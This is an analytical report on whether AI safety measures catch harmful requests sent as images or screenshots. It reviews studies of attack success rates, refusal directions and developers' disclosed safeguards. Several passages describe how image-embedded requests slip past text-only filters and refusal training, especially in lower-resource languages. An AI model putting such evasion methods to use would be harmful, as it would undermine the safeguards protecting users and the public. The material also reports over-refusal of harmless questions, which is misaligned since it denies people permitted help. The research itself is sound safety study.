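The table shows the input each safeguard would receive when the student asks for a summary. It describes an application whose developer has installed all of the safeguards, but many applications won't have them all.

| Safeguard | Separate OCR program, then a language model | Screenshot sent to a VLM | PDF sent as page images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter on the typed message | "Summarise this" | "Summarise this" | "Summarise this" |
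| Text filter on extracted text | The words that OCR found | Nothing, unless the developer adds OCR | The slide's embedded text, but not words in pasted pictures |
| Classifier that accepts images | The screenshot, if the application passes it on | The screenshot | The page images |
| Activation probe | Activations from the request and OCR text | Activations from the request and screenshot | Activations from the request, page images and text |
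| Refusal training | The request and OCR text | The request and screenshot | The request, page images and text |
| Output check | The summary | The summary | The summary |
| Account review | Whatever the developer keeps | Whatever the developer keeps | Whatever the developer keeps |

A text filter can receive everything the language model receives if the slides are first converted to text, either by a separate OCR program or by extracting the text from a PowerPoint file. If the model receives the image itself and the filter doesn't, the filter misses any words that appear only in the image.

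PDFs are an awkward case because they can contain both text and images. If a slide's commands appear only in a pasted picture of a terminal, a text filter would receive only the slide's other text, which looks fairly harmless, while the model can read the whole slide.

### What developers disclose

For written answers about uploaded images, OpenAI's 2023 account is more specific than its recent ones. The company wrote then that it extracted the words from images and scored them. In the safeguards sections of its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards, OpenAI says that its monitor scans the "messages in the conversation", but it doesn't say whether those messages include attached screenshots, and neither section mentions OCR. OpenAI makes clear in both sections that the monitor examines generated answers, so the monitor should at least receive the text that a model writes about a slide.

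Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes automatic blocking of prohibited and high-risk cyber requests. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as layers of protection, but doesn't specify whether the classifiers receive images. In its 2025 overview, Anthropic says it builds its classifiers from Claude models, which can accept images in ordinary use. The classifiers might therefore be able to read a slide, but the only image check it names there is the hash comparison for child abuse material.

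Meta and Mistral describe classifiers that any developer can install, but their documentation doesn't show which checks a particular chat assistant uses. A student using an application built on one of their models can't assume that its developer added an image classifier.

The checks may exist despite these omissions. OpenAI says its public account of the safeguards leaves out details that could help attackers, and those details plausibly include whether a filter can read screenshots. Outsiders can measure how often a complete system refuses a request, but they usually can't tell from a refusal alone which safeguard caused it.

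## Why might refusal training on text fail to carry over to images?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model that declines a typed request may not decline the same words in a screenshot, even though refusal training applies to everything the model receives. Earlier safety training may not extend to images, or adding vision to the language model may weaken that training. The training examples may include too few harmful images, and models may reason less when they respond to an image. Some requests are also harmful only when the image and the typed text are combined.

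How well each explanation fits depends on how the developer built the model. Many open models are modular, meaning that the developer attached a vision encoder to a finished language model. According to *Seeing the Threat* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025), early modular models such as LLaVA 1.5 got their safety behaviour mainly from the language model. Later ones, such as Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, also had some safety training after the parts were joined. Natively multimodal models, such as Gemma-4-31B, learn from images and text together.

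### Attaching vision to a finished language model

Developers of a model like LLaVA first freeze the vision encoder and the language model and train only the projector between them, until the language model can caption each picture correctly. The visual tokens the projector produces can be good enough for captioning and still differ greatly from word tokens, and the language model learned to refuse from words alone.

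*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how adding an image shifts the model's internal representation of a request away from the region where its safety training took place. *VLM-Guard* (2025) reports that this shift blurs a distinction between harmful and harmless requests that is clear in the language model alone. Researchers often also use "modality gap" for the distance between image and text representations, but "representation gap" is a clearer name because the distance is inside the model and is not a difference in behaviour.

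Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, measured the distance between image tokens and text tokens, called the modality gap, in a handful of older open models. In one LLaVA model, image tokens were more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens were from each other. They also gave each model 750 harmful typed prompts with related pictures, and models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers (correlation 0.71).

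A correlation across so few models could have another cause, so the training experiment by Yang and colleagues is stronger evidence. They added a penalty for the distance between image and text tokens while training the projector, and used no safety examples. The rate of unsafe answers fell by up to 16.3%.

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation* supports the same conclusion without any retraining. Correcting the shift in LLaVA-7B's representations while the model ran reduced the rate of unsafe answers to requests with images from 61.53% to as little as 3.15%. The model had kept its ability to refuse, but requests with images often failed to trigger it.

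### Did adding vision erode the safety training?

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* that adding vision to a language model can also weaken its safety training. They filtered unsafe text and images out of the new training data before adding vision to Llama 2 Chat 7B, which had extensive safety training. The model's average attack success rate on typed requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On benchmarks with images, the rate was 96.2%.

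The rise on typed requests shows that the model had become less safe in general. It also refused only 19.6% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, down from 68%. Erosion can therefore explain why an older VLM is less safe than the language model inside it, but it can't by itself explain why a model would refuse a typed request and answer the same request as an image.

Lee and colleagues restored the refusals by training the model on safety examples after adding vision, which cut the attack success rate to 0.7% on both kinds of benchmark. But the model then refused 73.2% of the harmless questions, and its average score on general image tasks fell from 64.3% to 42.3%.

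### Safety examples that were mostly typed

The same researchers tested whether the type of safety example matters. They trained two copies of a VLM built on another language model, Tulu 2 7B, to prefer safe answers. One copy learned from typed examples and the other from examples with images.

| Safety training | ASR, typed requests | ASR, requests with images | Refusals of harmless typed questions |
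|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| Typed examples | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| Examples with images | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Typed examples made the model noticeably safer on typed requests but hardly helped with images. On one benchmark, which puts the harmful words in an image as a screenshot does, typed examples lowered the attack success rate only from 94.8% to 87.6%, while examples with images lowered it to 21.0%. The two sets of examples came from different datasets, so the images may not account for the whole difference.

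Learning to refuse harmful requests in images doesn't automatically carry over to typed requests either. In another version of the Llama 2 experiment, Lee and colleagues mixed image safety examples into the training that added vision. The resulting model had an ASR of 3.1% on image benchmarks and 44.8% on typed ones. The benchmarks contain different requests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the model seems to refuse more reliably when a request is in the same format as its safety examples.

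Some earlier results suggested that refusal training on text examples was enough for images too. *VLSBench* (2024) suggests this was because the typed question in many image safety benchmarks already reveals the harm, so a model can pass without understanding the picture. A student's request to "summarise this" reveals nothing about the slide, so success on those benchmarks is poor evidence of how a model will handle screenshots.

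A model can also recognise something harmful in an image without treating it as harmful. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, tested eight VLMs on 75 unsafe concepts using about 1,500 images. Most models recognised the concepts accurately but sometimes classified them as safe. The open models' ability to identify unsafe concepts also differed consistently between images and text. Further training on images improved their judgement, as one would expect if they had seen too few such examples.

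### Does shorter reasoning lead to fewer refusals?

Sun and colleagues found that models often skip step-by-step reasoning when text is presented as an image. A model that skips this reasoning might also miss a reason to refuse. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak.

Longer reasoning doesn't appear to guarantee that a model will refuse more harmful images. *TokenSwap* (2026) found that the accuracy gap between text and images is smaller in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but refusals may not follow the same pattern. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* compared Qwen3.5-9B with its "thinking" variant. With a neutral typed instruction, the standard model refused 93.4% of harmful pictures and 100% of images of harmful text, while the thinking variant refused 50.8% and 93.9%. This is only one pair of models, so the result may not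 hold for others.

### When only the combination is harmful

A picture and a typed message can each be harmless alone but make a harmful request together, so the model has to interpret them in combination.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with a benchmark built at Apple, which has 8,187 pairs of real images and typed messages covering 15 categories of harm. One example pairs a picture of a rooftop with a remark about falling. The remark would mean little beside most pictures, but here it suggests a risk of suicide. No category is devoted to hacking, though a few examples concern it.

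The researchers labelled the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers material that refers to something harmful in an educational or informative way, and a model should respond to it helpfully but with caution. Of the 27 possible patterns of labels, 17 occurred in practice, partly because clearly unsafe text never makes a safe combination. The rooftop example is safe–safe–unsafe (image, text, combination). A slide about attacks with a request to summarise it would probably be borderline–safe–borderline.

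The final version of the paper covers 17 models but breaks down the results by pattern for only five. When the researchers asked these models to label the pairs, accuracy was above 90% where the image or text gave a clear signal on its own, but fell to between 20% and 55% where the models had to combine the two. Random guessing among the three labels would score 33%. In 34% of the errors, the model had labelled the image and the text correctly but mislabelled the combination, so misreading the image can't explain those errors.

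These figures measure how well the models label a pair, not whether they comply with it. A model might mislabel a request and still refuse it. The range of 20 to 55% is also imprecise because the safe–safe–unsafe pattern is rare in the dataset. Palaskar and colleagues report 126 comparisons between pairs of annotators for it, which suggests only about 40 examples if each had three annotators.

On the simpler task of separating unsafe pairs from all others, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for the highest F1 score among the models at 74.6, compared with 91.0 for human annotators. F1 balances missed harms against false alarms. The newest models tested date from 2025, and later models may do better.

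Palaskar and colleagues also had five models describe the image and the text before judging them together. This helped the weaker models, raising GPT-4o's F1 score on the three-label task from 45.8 to 54.4. The scores of Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B barely changed, so skipping these steps is at most part of the problem.

Students are more likely to encounter the opposite error. The models tended to label safe and borderline pairs as unsafe whenever one part looked unsafe, even when the user asked an educational question about an alarming image.

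For two models, the researchers measured refusals as well as labels. They ran each model first with a general instruction stressing harmlessness, then with one stressing helpfulness.

| Model and instruction | Safe pairs refused | Borderline pairs refused | Unsafe pairs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5, harmlessness | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5, helpfulness | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
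| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, harmlessness | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, helpfulness | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

When the instruction stressed helpfulness, Gemini 1.5 refused far fewer borderline pairs, but it also refused barely half of the unsafe ones. Palaskar and colleagues conclude that the instruction changed the model's threshold for refusing without improving its judgement. That may be slightly harsh, since the gap between its refusal rates for unsafe and borderline pairs grew from 28 to 44 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-32B did worse on all three kinds of pair with the same emphasis on helpfulness.

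A model can understand an image and the accompanying text but still misjudge the combined request, so better alignment between image and word tokens wouldn't solve this problem. It could happen if the student asked for help applying an ordinary slide to a hospital's server. The problem matters less for a screenshot of a complete harmful request, because the words in that image are harmful by themselves.

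### The case that refusals should transfer

If a VLM represents words in a screenshot much as it represents typed words, its refusal training should apply to both. Researchers have tested whether the representations are similar by examining the activations of open models.

One common tool is the refusal direction. Researchers record a model's activations for typed requests that it refuses and for others that it answers. They average each group and subtract one average from the other:

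d = μ(refused) − μ(answered)

The more closely the activations for a new input point along d, the stronger the model's internal signal to refuse it.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, calculated this direction from typed requests alone and used it to strengthen refusals of images in five open models. The unmodified models refused to describe 0.2% to 22.9% of unsafe pictures. With the direction amplified, they refused 43.3% to 78.5% of unsafe pictures and at most 10.3% of safe ones. The direction could separate safe from unsafe pictures this well only if the models represent harm in pictures and words in partly the same way.

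However, the transfer was imperfect because even safe images produced a strong refusal signal. D'Incà and colleagues first had to subtract the part of the signal caused by the presence of any image. Without that correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images.

An image can also push a model towards answering. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a harmless image causes a shift that makes answers more likely. This shift partly overlapped with the refusal direction from typed requests, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, however, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful typed requests without an image and 88 to 99% with one.

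The refusal signal also tends to be weaker when the harm is visual. *V-DEAL* (2026) found that, in six models, harmful video content usually produced a weaker signal than explicitly harmful typed text.

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* looked for individual neurons that refusals depend on. The researchers found 48 to 130 such neurons per model for harmful text, around 0.01% of the total. For harmful pictures they found zero to nine, which had little consistent effect when tested on pictures from other sources. Refusals of harmful pictures also depended partly on the text neurons. The models therefore seem to have one main refusal mechanism, which responds most reliably to text. The researchers caution that visual safety may be spread across many neurons rather than absent, and they examined only the language model, not the vision encoder.

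For slides, the difference between a picture of something harmful and an image of harmful words matters most. With a neutral typed instruction, all ten models refused images of harmful text more often than harmful pictures. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of the text images and 57.8% of the pictures. The researchers think that reading the words activates the mechanism the model uses for typed text. Much of the evidence that refusal training fails to carry over comes from pictures of scenes and objects, so it probably overstates the problem for legible screenshots of text. However, the study used requests that models usually refuse when typed, and refusals of less obviously harmful requests may carry over less well.

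### Models trained on images and text together

The evidence so far suggests that training a model on both text and images doesn't remove the problem. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* tested six modular models and four natively multimodal ones. On average, the modular models refused 68% of harmful pictures and 87% of images of harmful text. The natively multimodal models refused 61% and 89%, so their gap was no smaller. Four models are a small sample, especially as two of them are variants of Qwen3.5-9B, but text refusals were concentrated in a few neurons in both groups.

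*Modal Aphasia* (2025) found a related failure in Janus-Pro, a model that produces both text and images. The researchers used feet as a harmless stand-in for an unsafe concept and trained the model, with text alone, to refuse requests for pictures of them. It learned to refuse requests that used the ordinary word but could still draw feet. The experiment tested image generation, not image reading, but it shows that safety training in one modality can fail to carry over to another, even within a single model.

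The representation gap and the erosion of earlier training best explain the failures of older modular models such as LLaVA, where researchers could measure the effects of attaching vision. Natively multimodal models don't have vision attached late in training, but their developers may still have used mostly typed safety examples, and the models may still struggle to judge a picture and a message together. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's GPT models, so they have to infer from the models' behavior how well refusals carry over to images.

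## Do models comply more often when a harmful request arrives as an image?

The answer depends on the model and on what the image contains. Older open models refused less often when part of a harmful request appeared in an image. But in two studies, GPT-4o gave harmful answers three to five times as often to typed prompts as to image prompts. Its successor, GPT-5, showed almost no difference.

A clean test would give the same model the same words twice, once typed and once as an image, and score both answers the same way. Most of the available studies differ from this in some way. Some reword the request or leave part of it typed, and others count a typed request with a photograph beside it as an image prompt. Most report an attack success rate (ASR), but a few report refusals, where a higher figure is safer.

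### Older and newer open models

Downer and colleagues tested two sizes each of the open models LLaVA 1.6 and VILA 1.5. They gave each model harmful requests as typed text, then the same requests with the key phrases in an image and the rest typed. The models often failed to understand the second version, so the researchers compared refusal rates only among requests a model had understood, meaning that it either refused or gave a relevant answer. All four models refused less often with the image. The drop was especially large for harmful medical requests, which the models had refused fairly reliably as text.

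Sending cyberattack requests as images made little difference to how often the models complied, because they refused so few of the typed versions. The requests came from a dataset based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This result doesn't show that images are safe for hacking requests, since a model that usually refuses the typed versions could react very differently to images.

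Two details of the method make the comparison less reliable. Another model shortened any request longer than 200 characters before the key phrases went into the image, so the wording changed along with the format. This could have raised or lowered the measured effect. Human reviewers also checked 80 examples and found that the software had missed at least one key phrase in a quarter of them, which left some of the harmful content in the typed part. This probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

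Newer open models lose fewer refusals. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, the researchers gave ten models 472 harmful requests, both typed and as images of text with a neutral typed instruction. The average refusal rate was 93% for typed requests and 88% for images. Six of the ten models show the range:

| Model | Refusals, typed | Refusals, image of text |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% |
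| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% |

The first three models had the largest drops and the three lowest refusal rates for typed requests. Size seems to matter as well as age. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the 2-billion-parameter model dropped 13 points, the 8-billion model 2 points and the 32-billion model almost nothing.

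### The effect of language

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) tested whether images have the same effect in different languages. They machine-translated an English collection of harmful requests into six other languages. In June 2025, they gave three random samples of 140 requests to three models, both as typed text and as images of the same words with no typed message. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal.

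The table shows the ASR for typed text followed by the ASR for images. The second and third rows are averages across three languages.

| Language of the request | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| German, Spanish and French | 1% → 14% | 4% → 6% | 2% → 4% |
| Czech, Slovenian and Valencian | 1% → 23% | 4% → 16% | 5% → 22% |

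Images raised the ASR most in lower-resource languages, which have less text available for training. Derner and Batistič conclude that images weaken safeguards in general, but their English results don't show this clearly, since the ASR rose slightly for two models and fell for the third. One percentage point is one or two requests in a sample of 140, so the English change for Qwen2-VL-72B is too small to mean anything.

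GPT-4.1 mini complied far more often when a request was both in Slovenian and in an image than when only one of these was true. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 2% for typed Slovenian, 5% for English images and 21% for Slovenian images. Perhaps each change slightly weakens the signal to refuse, and both together weaken it enough for the model to answer, but the study didn't test this.

The researchers only spot-checked the translations, so awkward wording may have affected some results. They also ran no statistical tests. None of the collection's seven categories is devoted to hacking. The first row of the table applies to a student with slides in English.

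### When typed prompts work better

*Reading Between the Pixels* reports a very different result for four models. Researchers at Cisco sent each model 1,000 jailbreak prompts as typed text and then as images with a neutral typed instruction. They repeated the image test with different font sizes, and the table uses each model's highest ASR across those sizes. Other changes to the images' appearance raised the ASR further on two models, by at most half a point.

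| Model | ASR, text | ASR, image | Modality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | −27.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | −25.0 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | −9.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | −0.7 points |

Text had an advantage because people and automated tools had built the attack prompts to work as text. Software that tunes a prompt's wording against language models produced 229 of them. These made up less than a quarter of the prompts but accounted for about half of GPT-4o's harmful answers to typed text. Their attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 76.4% as text to 4.9% as images.

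However, that group doesn't explain the whole gap. Without it, the published rates imply an ASR of about 23% for text and 8% for images on GPT-4o, and about 43% and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The remaining prompts were also designed for typed input, so excluding the group reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The tuned prompts still worked as images on Qwen3-VL-4B, which answered them harmfully 72% of the time as text and 73% as images.

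The researchers ran the three commercial models with the hosting platform's guardrails turned off, so their results reflect the models' own refusals more than the separate filters a product might add. In a product with a text-only filter on typed messages, the gap could shrink or reverse.

### Two generations of commercial models

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), a study from the data company Appen, found almost the same gap for GPT-4o with different prompts and human judges. It used 726 prompts written by 26 red teamers, who test systems by attacking them. Half the prompts were text-only and half included an image, and each image prompt had a text-only equivalent that used the same strategy. The prompts sought help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour.

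The team tested four models in a first phase and their successors in a second. Raters scored each answer from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful" without knowing which model had produced it or whether the prompt had included an image. The two phases produced 82,256 ratings. The paper's appendix gives these rates:

| Developer | First-phase model | ASR, image | ASR, text | Second-phase model | ASR, image | ASR, text |
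|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 9% | 30% | GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5% | 12% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 61% | 63% | Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 47% | 31% | Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

Text prompts succeeded more often than image prompts on three of the four first-phase models. In the second phase, they had a clear lead only on Pixtral Large. GPT-5's attack success rate (ASR) was almost the same for images and text, mostly because its image ASR was three times GPT-4o's. Its text ASR was only four points lower than GPT-4o's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher ASR than its predecessor for both kinds of prompt.

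The number of raters also changed, from 17 in the first phase to 12 in the second, so some of the apparent difference between generations could come from the raters. This matters less when comparing images with text on the same model, because each phase used one group of raters for both.

### A discrepancy in the first-phase figures

The paper's main text gives different figures for the first phase. It reports attack success rates of 6.7% for images and 4.3% for text on GPT-4o, 72% and 63% on Pixtral 12B, and 36% and 32% on Qwen VL Plus. The rate is higher for images on all three models, which contradicts the conclusion in the next paragraph that text was more effective across all models.

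*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), an earlier paper on the first phase alone, reports rates within two percentage points of those in the 2026 appendix. For GPT-4o, it reports 8% for images and 30% for text.

Some of the stray figures may have come from the earlier paper's statistical estimates of each model's overall chance of giving a harmful answer, which cover images and text together. The estimates are 6.7% for GPT-4o, 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 71.5% for Pixtral 12B. The 2026 text gives the same values, rounded, as the image rates for GPT-4o and Pixtral 12B, and it puts Claude Sonnet 3.5 below 3% for both formats. The team may have copied the wrong column, though this wouldn't account for every figure.

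The appendix is more reliable than the main text. Ford and colleagues report that between the phases, the ASR of OpenAI's models rose by 18 points for images and fell by 4 for text. These changes match the appendix but not the main text. The appendix also contradicts two of their general statements. They write that text was more effective on every first-phase model, but Qwen VL Plus had a much higher ASR with images, an exception that Van Doren and Ford had pointed out. They also say Pixtral 12B had the largest modality gap, but its gap of two points was the smallest.

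The study also reports refusals inconsistently. In the main text, the Claude models refuse outright most often, but in an appendix table GPT-4o does. It would be unwise to use refusal rates to explain the study's modality gaps until the team resolves this discrepancy.

### What counts as an image prompt

Only 89 of Appen's 363 image prompts had the harmful words in the image. Another 211 paired a harmless image with harmful typed text, and 63 paired a harmful image with harmless text. The harmful words were therefore typed in most of the image prompts, which may be one reason GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved so similarly in the two conditions. The paper doesn't give each model's ASR for the 89 prompts that most resemble a screenshot.

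Both this study and *Reading Between the Pixels* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its image ASR was similar in the two, at 19% and 22%, but its text ASR was 20% with Appen's prompts and 47% with Cisco's. This fits the idea that jailbreaks built for typed input raised Cisco's text ASR. But the studies also used different image prompts and different scoring, so the similar image rates may be a coincidence.

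Some recent commercial models refuse noticeably less often when a request combines a picture with typed text. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 972 typed harmful requests with versions that expressed the same intent through text and an image. Refusals fell from 83% to 57% on GPT-5.4 mini and from 69% to 47% on Gemini 3 Flash. On LLaVA 1.5, one of the older open models, they fell from 42% to under 1%.

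A vaguer request could also have caused that drop, so the researchers asked GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash to compare the two versions. The models judged that 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs had the same intent. This reasonably supports the comparison, although both judges were also among the models tested.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports an even larger difference. An image-based disguise succeeded in 40.9% of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for its text equivalent. A screenshot of a plainly worded request isn't disguised in this way, so a model that can read it has the complete request in ordinary language.

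This distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between studies. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-9B refused images of harmful text at least as often as typed requests, while GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash refused less often when part of the request was in a picture and the rest was typed. The comparison isn't exact because the models differ. Still, a high attack success rate for pictures or disguised requests is weak evidence about screenshots of text.

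### The effect of attaching any image

Replacing typed text with an image of that text changes two things at once. The typed message no longer contains the words, and the model now receives an image. The blank-canvas experiments in *The Uncontrolled Variable* show that adding an image can affect the answer by itself.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding a blank image to harmful typed requests lowered the attack success rate on three of four commercial models. The largest drop was on Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 18% to 0%. But on the open model Pixtral 12B, adding a blank image raised the rate from 48% to 81%.

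The effect can change direction within one model. When the researchers tested Qwen3-VL-8B with four disguised versions of harmful requests, the blank image lowered the attack success rate for three of the disguises and raised it for the fourth, though the increase was not quite statistically significant.

To separate the two changes, a study needs a third condition, in which the model receives the typed request with a blank image. If R is the refusal rate, the total difference can then be split into two parts:

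R(image of text) − R(typed) = [R(image of text) − R(typed + blank)] + [R(typed + blank) − R(typed)]

The first bracket measures the effect of moving the words into the image, and the second measures the effect of attaching any image at all. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* includes all three conditions. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the figures are:

−13.3 = −23.3 + 10.0

Attaching a blank image made this model refuse 10 points more often, so comparing typed text directly with images of text would have understated by almost half the effect of moving the words into the image. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, attaching a blank image and moving the words into the image both reduced refusals, by 10.1 and 7.4 points. The separation of the two effects is slightly imperfect because the images of text also came with a neutral typed instruction, which may have had its own effect.

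Downer and colleagues, Derner and Batistič, Ford and colleagues and the Cisco team all left out the blank-image condition, so part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 25-point drop in the Cisco study could be a reaction to receiving any image, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The practical result is the same for a user, who can't send a screenshot without attaching an image. But a developer trying to fix a weakness needs to know whether it comes from adding an image or from moving the request's text into one.

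### Whether the model could read the request

A low ASR can also mean that the model misunderstood the questions. Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) call the resulting answers "safe by accident" in *MSTS*. They wrote 400 prompts, each pairing a short typed sentence with a photograph so that only the combination is unsafe. Human annotators labelled the answers of ten models from 2024.

Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to only 7.3% of the prompts, but 53% of its answers were safe only because it missed the danger, often by misunderstanding the prompt or asking what the user meant. Such accidentally safe answers averaged 28.5% across the seven open models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no unsafe answers, and only 2.5% of its answers were accidentally safe, so its results are much better evidence of safety.

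The researchers also gave two models typed versions of the prompts, with the photograph's contents described in words. The models misunderstood fewer of these and gave fewer unsafe answers, so in that test better understanding made them safer. But Röttger and colleagues warn that a model that is safe only because it misunderstands might give unsafe answers if it were slightly more capable.

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, GPT-4o gave fewer harmful answers to images than to typed prompts, and poor reading is unlikely to explain the difference. When the lettering was too small to read reliably, its attack success rate (ASR) dropped to 0.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's dropped to 1.2%. But even with larger, legible lettering, GPT-4o's ASR levelled off below 8%, compared with 35.6% for typed prompts.

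Derner and Batistič's Slovenian results are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 mini refused 79% of typed requests and 54% of image requests, a fall of 25 points, while harmful answers rose by 19 points. The other 6 points seem to be answers that were neither refusals nor harmful, and the model may have misread the request in some of these cases.

### Starting rates and scoring

The ASR for typed text limits how large a gap a study can find in each direction. Since no rate can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, the modality gap Δ has these limits:

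−ASR(text) ≤ Δ ≤ 100% − ASR(text)

Typed English requests had an attack success rate of only 1% on GPT-4.1 mini, so images could hardly have done worse. The Cisco researchers began with jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4o 36% of the time as text, which left much more room for images to do worse. A study that begins with plain requests that models nearly always refuse is therefore more likely to find that images increase compliance, while one that begins with successful text attacks is more likely to find that they reduce it. Both results can be correct, but each applies to the kind of request the researchers chose.

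The studies also define a harmful answer differently. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, the GPT-4o judge counted an attack as successful if the answer contained any information a malicious person might find useful, even with warnings around it. This lenient standard probably raised the success rates for both text and images. Derner and Batistič also used a GPT-4o judge but asked it whether the answer was harmful or inappropriate. An accurate, general explanation of a hacking technique could count as a success under the first standard and as harmless under the second.

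Refusals can fall by more than harmful help rises. *MMAligner* used GPT-5.4 mini to classify the answers that four open models gave when they didn't refuse the image versions. Averaged across the models, 61% addressed the harmful request, 31% addressed it in part and 7% were off topic. The 26-point fall in GPT-5.4 mini's own refusals may therefore overstate the increase in useful help it gave.

Answer length could also affect the scores. Sun and colleagues found that models write much shorter answers when ordinary test questions arrive as images. If the same is true of harmful requests, an answer to an image might contain less usable detail, and a judge might rate it less harmful even though the model was just as willing to help. None of the four main comparisons reports answer length.

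These differences matter for offensive security because many requests fall between the extremes that the studies tested. Models seldom refuse to explain port scanning, and they often refuse to help attack a named system. Requests for working commands or code fall in between, and a small change in how readily a model refuses could determine whether it complies with them. Only Downer and colleagues tested cyberattack requests separately, and their results were inconclusive. None of the comparisons on commercial models reports separate results for hacking requests, and all of those models predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

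## What do developers report about their current models?

OpenAI has published its own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in the independent comparisons. The company has included results for harmful requests containing images in its system cards since GPT-4V in 2023, so readers can also compare its models over time.

### The 2023 screenshot tests

OpenAI tested GPT-4V on screenshots of known text jailbreaks and screenshots of a text refusal dataset. The 100% refusal rate it reported applies only to the refusal dataset.

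Neither test was specifically about hacking. The card's list of evaluations has a cybersecurity heading, but the only entry under it measures how accurately the model could solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

OpenAI's later image tests are harder to relate to screenshots because the company describes the inputs only as disallowed combinations of text and images. That could mean a typed request beside a photograph or a whole sentence inside a picture, and independent researchers got quite different results from those two kinds of input.

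OpenAI also changed its measure. In 2023 it counted refusals, and it now counts answers that contain nothing its policies prohibit. It called the new measure "not_unsafe" until it switched to "safe completion" for GPT-6 Astra. Refusals and cautious general answers both pass. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains the matching change in training: in dual-use fields such as cybersecurity, a general answer may be harmless when a detailed one would help an attacker. Under the new measure, a model that explained what port scanning is could score as safe, but so would one that misread the image and answered a different question.

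### GPT-5 and GPT-5.2

The table gives the percentage of safe answers to image inputs. The GPT-4o and GPT-5 figures come from Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a third-party listing of benchmark results. The GPT-5.2 figures come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Category | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
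|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9% | 96.8% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| Extremism | 96.4% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Illicit | 94.6% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Attack planning | 95.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 98.0% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.1% |
| Erotic content | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

None of the six categories is cybersecurity. "Illicit" is the most likely to include some hacking requests, but OpenAI doesn't break it down. GPT-5.2 Thinking gave no unsafe answers in that category.

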